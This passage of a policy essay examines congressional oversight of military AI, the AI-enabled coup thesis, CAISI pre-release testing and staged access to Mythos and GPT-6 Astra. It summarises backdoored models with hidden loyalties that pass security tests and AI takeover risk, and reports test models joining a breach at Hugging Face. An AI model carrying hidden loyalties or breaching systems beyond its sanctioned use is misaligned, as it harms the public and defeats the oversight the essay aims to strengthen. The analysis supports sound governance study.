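The committee would also have to know how the model was used. Ranking targets for a person to study over two days differs from ranking them for approval in twenty seconds, even if the software and contract are the same. A briefing on a military operation may describe the strike without mentioning the model. The abandoned inventory of high-impact uses could have filled part of this gap, if the committee had known to ask for it.

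A record of the model's refusals would show whether the supplier's safety training still has any effect and what officers tried to do. If the model refused thirty requests in a month, the committee should ask what they were and whether anyone then had the supplier retrain it. No known law currently requires the Pentagon to report refusals.

A count of errors is of little use without the total number of recommendations and the number of errors that officers caught. Forty wrong identifications are much more alarming among 200 recommendations than among 20,000, and more alarming if officers caught two of them than if they caught thirty-eight. The incident programmes in both 2027 drafts would collect some of this information. The Senate's requirement to keep records of how a system chose its targets would help explain individual mistakes, but it applies to autonomous weapons and might not cover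 a model that only advises.

Secrecy doesn't prevent Congress from asking for these five things. The reports could follow its existing rule on weapons waivers, which combines a public notice with a classified annex. The Pentagon could report publicly that it had deployed a model for targeting and give the committees the model's version, refusals and error rates in a classified annex. Preparing the reports would take work, particularly if the Pentagon replaces its models every few months, but it needs most of the same records to know whether the models work well.

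A fully informed committee might still fail to act. For years the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Members who objected could not explain their objections in public, and Congress ended the programme only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Cleared legislators can question officials in private and add a restriction to a secret annex to the budget. But to pass a law the president opposes, they need votes from colleagues and pressure from voters, and they can't get much of either while the facts are secret.

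## Whether security agencies get more capable AI than everyone else

Legislators and judges would find it even harder to check security agencies that also had much better AI than they did. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes where such an imbalance could lead. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discusses the paper at length in an interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025).

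### How AI could make a coup easier

People who seize power illegally have always needed many soldiers to obey them and many officials to keep the government running, any of whom can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders didn't carry out orders to drag legislators out, and parliament voted to end martial law within hours.

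Davidson and colleagues argue that AI more capable than people could remove this dependence. A president or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the officeholder instead of the law. Someone inside a lab could train a hidden loyalty into a model. The model would pass its security tests, and after the military deployed it, it would act for that person. Or a small group could have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use them to gain power until it could stage a coup.

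Loyal AI systems would be dangerous if they did enough of the army's work, even if everyone had the same model. The danger from exclusive access depends on who has which model and when, and there is some public evidence about this.

The paper recommends that labs write and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, audit the models for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. It also recommends that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the labs more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A model that refuses to help with a coup would partly replace soldiers who refuse to take part in one. But a supplier that trains a military model to refuse less often would have to ensure that it still refuses to help with a coup, and outsiders would need a way to check this.

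The argument is open to several objections. It concerns AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, which a model that summarises reports or finds software flaws can't do. Evidence from 2026 can therefore show whether access is becoming more exclusive, but not that such a coup is possible. Competition could also prevent any group from staying far ahead for long. Sharing the strongest models widely would give more people the chance to misuse them. The proposal is to share them with several parties rather than everyone, which reduces this problem, but someone would still have to choose the parties.

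Commenters on the paper's page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, debated how AI-enabled coups relate to the risk that AI systems seize power for themselves. One argued that a person attempting such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If so, preventing these coups would also make an AI takeover less likely.

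### What the government sees before release

The US government's main AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before and after release. CAISI had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

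Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says that under the May agreements, developers may give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. This makes sense for testing, because if a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, testers learn that the refusal works but not how much the model knows. The arrangement also means that a government office may hold a less restricted version than any customer. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, and nothing public shows that it passes these versions to one.

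President Trump gave the security agencies a more direct role on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* orders officials to design a voluntary framework under which labs can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, in consultation with other officials and based on a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had caused alarm in Washington in April, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

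Under the text of the order, the 30 days come before the lab releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Press reports usually described them as a period before public release, but a lab might keep the model among those partners for weeks or months first. The government could therefore have a model much more than 30 days before the public, though at most 30 days before the trusted partners.

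The order leaves it to the framework to set any rules on how the government may use a model during this time. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified and that only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are known to have reviewed a draft. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations or only test it.

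Several limits weaken the arrangement. Labs don't have to take part, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, said the order was meant for models that represent a big step in hacking ability, not for every new version.

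The government's influence over who else gets a model may matter more than its own head start. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use this influence against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Three weeks after the order, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, Sam Altman supported extensive testing but said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the delay a short-term step, but it shows that the government can influence a release under a voluntary system.

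### Who got Mythos and Astra

Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are the two best documented cases of staged access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, 12 of which it named, because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a broad release. Axios, citing two sources, reported that the NSA was one of the others, according to Business Today's *Despite blacklist, NSA is reportedly using Anthropic’s Mythos*. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* says Axios also reported that British intelligence services had access through Britain's AI Security Institute, while Business Today's summary of the Axios report says only that Britain did.

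On 2 June, Anthropic said it would offer Mythos to 150 more organisations, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The same week, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers at the agency were adapting the model and supporting its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations.

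The NSA's access was not secure either. Later in June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version, after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Commerce Department was also barring foreign nationals from the model at the time. An intelligence agency may have a model that the public lacks and still depend on the supplier and the White House to keep it.

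OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some cybersecurity customers got it that day and other paying customers were to get it later, but users on the free or cheapest plans were not, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI said the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

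The table shows what is publicly known about each group's access.

| Who | Claude Mythos | Safeguards on Mythos | GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before April 2026 | Set by Anthropic | Before September 2026 | Set by OpenAI |
| CAISI | Apparently had Mythos 5.1 by September | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| NSA | Reportedly had Mythos Preview by April; parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 in June | Not public; reportedly allow offensive operations | Not public | Not public |
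| Other federal agencies | Officials sought wider access in spring; result not public | Not public | Available under a purchasing deal from 1 October | OpenAI promises "strong safeguards" |
| Selected organisations | About 40 in April; 150 more announced in June | Not public | Some cybersecurity customers on 3 September | Full cyber capabilities only for a small group of testers |
| The public | No access to Mythos Preview | Does not apply | Most paying customers after 3 September | Refuses advanced cyber requests |

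Most of the gaps in the table are in the government rows. Anthropic and OpenAI announce when customers can use a model, but an intelligence agency has no reason to announce when it starts using one. This makes it easy to underestimate the agencies' access, but also to overestimate it, because the agencies rarely correct exaggerated claims.

Mythos is the best evidence that a security agency had a more capable model than the public had. Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about. An agency that knows of such a flaw can use it to break into computers until someone fixes it. The NSA was among the first to have Mythos, but dozens of other organisations also had it, including large technology companies and Wall Street firms, and some of them could use it to find and repair the same flaws.

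### How long an early lead lasts

*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If the claim is right, ordinary paying customers could buy a better model than Mythos, at least for general work, about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. They could not use it for hacking, because the public version of Astra refuses those requests.

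The NSA's lead in hacking may not have lasted much longer. By September Zhipu's open-weight model could reportedly build cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restrictions kept comparable abilities from the wider world for about five months. The exclusive lead that Davidson and colleagues fear would have to be larger or last longer.

A five-month lead can still matter in cyber operations. An agency can use a flaw to get into a network, install another way in and keep its access after the flaw becomes public. The leading labs also keep improving their models, so an agency that always gets the newest one can stay several months ahead even if everyone else soon catches up with the last. Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.1 by September, but it isn't known whether the NSA had that version.

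For ordinary government work, officials have often had to wait longer than companies. GPT-5.6 went to vetted partners on 26 June. According to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026), OpenAI had made it available for government work by 4 August, through a cloud service with the required federal security approval. The officials who examined GPT-5.6 before its launch had an advantage over the public, but their access didn't help federal employees who wanted to use the model for routine work such as writing reports.

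ChatGPT and Grok arrived on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil more than eight months after officials had promised them. New models probably take even longer to reach classified networks, because they need accreditation at each security level.

The Pentagon doesn't publish which versions run on its classified networks, so nobody outside can measure the delay. The slow approval process is good evidence that agencies lag in routine work, but weaker evidence about the NSA's hackers. They reportedly had Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, during a ban on Anthropic's products, with help from the company's engineers. A security agency can give most of its staff an old model while a small, important unit uses one of the newest.

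### Civilian agencies, Congress and the courts

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates government-wide discounts through its OneGov programme. In September 2026 it announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that halves the price of using ChatGPT models from 1 October. The discount is available to federal agencies in the executive, legislative and judicial branches, and to state, local and tribal governments, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*.

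OpenAI named Astra among the tools it wanted public servants to have. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that OpenAI also said agencies would get some access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform, at half price. "Some access" leaves unclear which cyber abilities are included and who qualifies for them. If a court could use them to find weaknesses in its own network, the deal would narrow the gap with the security agencies in cybersecurity, where that gap is best documented.

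Anthropic reached a similar agreement on 27 October, with a 40 per cent discount. It covers all the Claude models the company offers to government customers, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). Congress and the courts may still be unable to use Mythos, because Anthropic decides which models it offers to which customers. Anthropic's first deal with the GSA, in August 2025, had already included access for all three branches.

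Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. Business Today (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified these figures. They also don't show how many of the organisations are courts or congressional offices.

The Pentagon is not unusual in the scale of its access to AI. It counted 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil in the portal's first five months, but OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT before the new deal. Access is a weaker measure than use, but frontier models are clearly not limited to military and intelligence staff.

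Congress and the courts may find it harder to pay for heavy use. Under the new agreements, customers pay for the amount of text a model processes, whereas the old ones charged a nominal sum such as a dollar. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* reported that analysts at the research firm Gartner said customers have trouble predicting these costs. A lawyer on a committee's staff can have a model check a few hundred pages for very little. Running thousands of copies for weeks, for example to search a large agency's records for signs of misuse, would cost far more. An agency with a defence budget can afford that more easily, even if both pay the same price per request.

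The executive branch can also take access away. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February, the health department disabled Claude, which it had given to all its staff two months earlier. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that the GSA removed the company from its purchasing schedule. The schedule is one way Congress and the courts can buy Claude at the discounted price. They can also contract with a lab directly, and Judge Lin later struck down most of the government-wide ban. But a discount that an executive agency negotiates is not a dependable source of AI for the institutions meant to check the executive.

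The ban affected civilian agencies more than the NSA, which kept one of the most capable hacking models. The health department lost a tool for office work. According to MeriTalk, 17 former national security officials filed an October court brief supporting Anthropic that cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of how excluding the company could harm national security.

### A better model, or the same model with fewer limits

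An agency can have more capable AI than everyone else because its model can solve problems that other models can't, or because its version of much the same model refuses less often or comes with broader permission. The effect may look the same. If the public version of Astra refuses to write an exploit and a tester's version writes it, the tester has an ability that the public lacks, although the underlying model may be identical.

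For most work, the record supports the view that security agencies get AI with fewer restrictions rather than more capable AI. Claude Gov refuses less often, and the Pentagon may use models in ways that ordinary customers may not. But nobody has published evidence that Claude Gov or the adapted models on GenAI.mil are more capable than the commercial products.

Hacking is the exception, because the organisations with Mythos Preview had a model that was better at finding software flaws than anything on general sale in April. The NSA was reportedly one of them, and its staff may have had a further advantage because Anthropic's engineers adapted a version for them. The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report doesn't say what the engineers changed. They could have improved the model's skills, removed refusals or connected it to the agency's own tools.

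No public evidence shows that an American agency has a frontier model built only for the government that is generally more capable than its developer's other models. Such a model could exist in secret. But training one takes a great deal of money and computing power, and its developer would have a strong commercial reason to sell some version of it.

Classified data gives the agencies an advantage that doesn't depend on the model. A commercial customer and the NSA could both ask the same model who belongs to a certain network of people. The customer could supply news articles and public records, whereas the agency could add intercepted calls, purchased location data and satellite images. Agencies had such data long before language models, but they never had enough analysts to read all of it. A model that reads it quickly increases their advantage, and giving Congress the same model doesn't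 reduce it.

The remedy depends on the kind of advantage an agency has. If the agency has a better model, a lab can share that model with more institutions or release it sooner, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. The purchasing deals are a step in that direction. If the agency has the same model with fewer limits, a court gains little from a discounted subscription. Knowing which limits the supplier removed and how the agency used the less restricted model is more useful protection. Giving everyone the less restricted version of Astra would be a bad idea, because criminals would benefit as much as legislators.

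### The labs have the strongest models first

The developer always has a model before any agency does, and can use it for its own work for as long as it likes, without the safeguards that customers get. In summer 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing took part in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, Gulf News reported. Their hacking abilities had serious effects during the lab's own tests, with no customer involved. One of the models belonged to the GPT-5.6 family, according to Kelley.

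The argument about exclusive access applies to lab executives at least as much as to generals. Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI projects among the people who might attempt a coup, because they have access to the strongest systems and could build hidden loyalties into them. Although a lab has no army, it supplies the models that an army uses. Competition between labs gives some protection, as long as none of them gets far ahead.

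Early government access reduces this risk because CAISI's testers can find a dangerous ability or suspicious behaviour that the lab missed or preferred not to mention. It is better for someone outside the company to see the model before it goes into service. But the same access increases the executive branch's advantage over everyone else, especially when the NSA decides which models the government should see and may also want to use them.

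The June order doesn't resolve this conflict, because every official it names works for the president. It asks those officials to help choose "trusted partners" but gives no role to Congress, its auditors at the Government Accountability Office or the courts. The administration could give one of them a role without publishing a model or delaying its release. A small team of cleared auditors could test the same version as CAISI during the same 30 days and tell Congress what the model can do. The auditors wouldn't learn how the NSA uses the model afterwards, but legislators would know what kind of tool to ask about.
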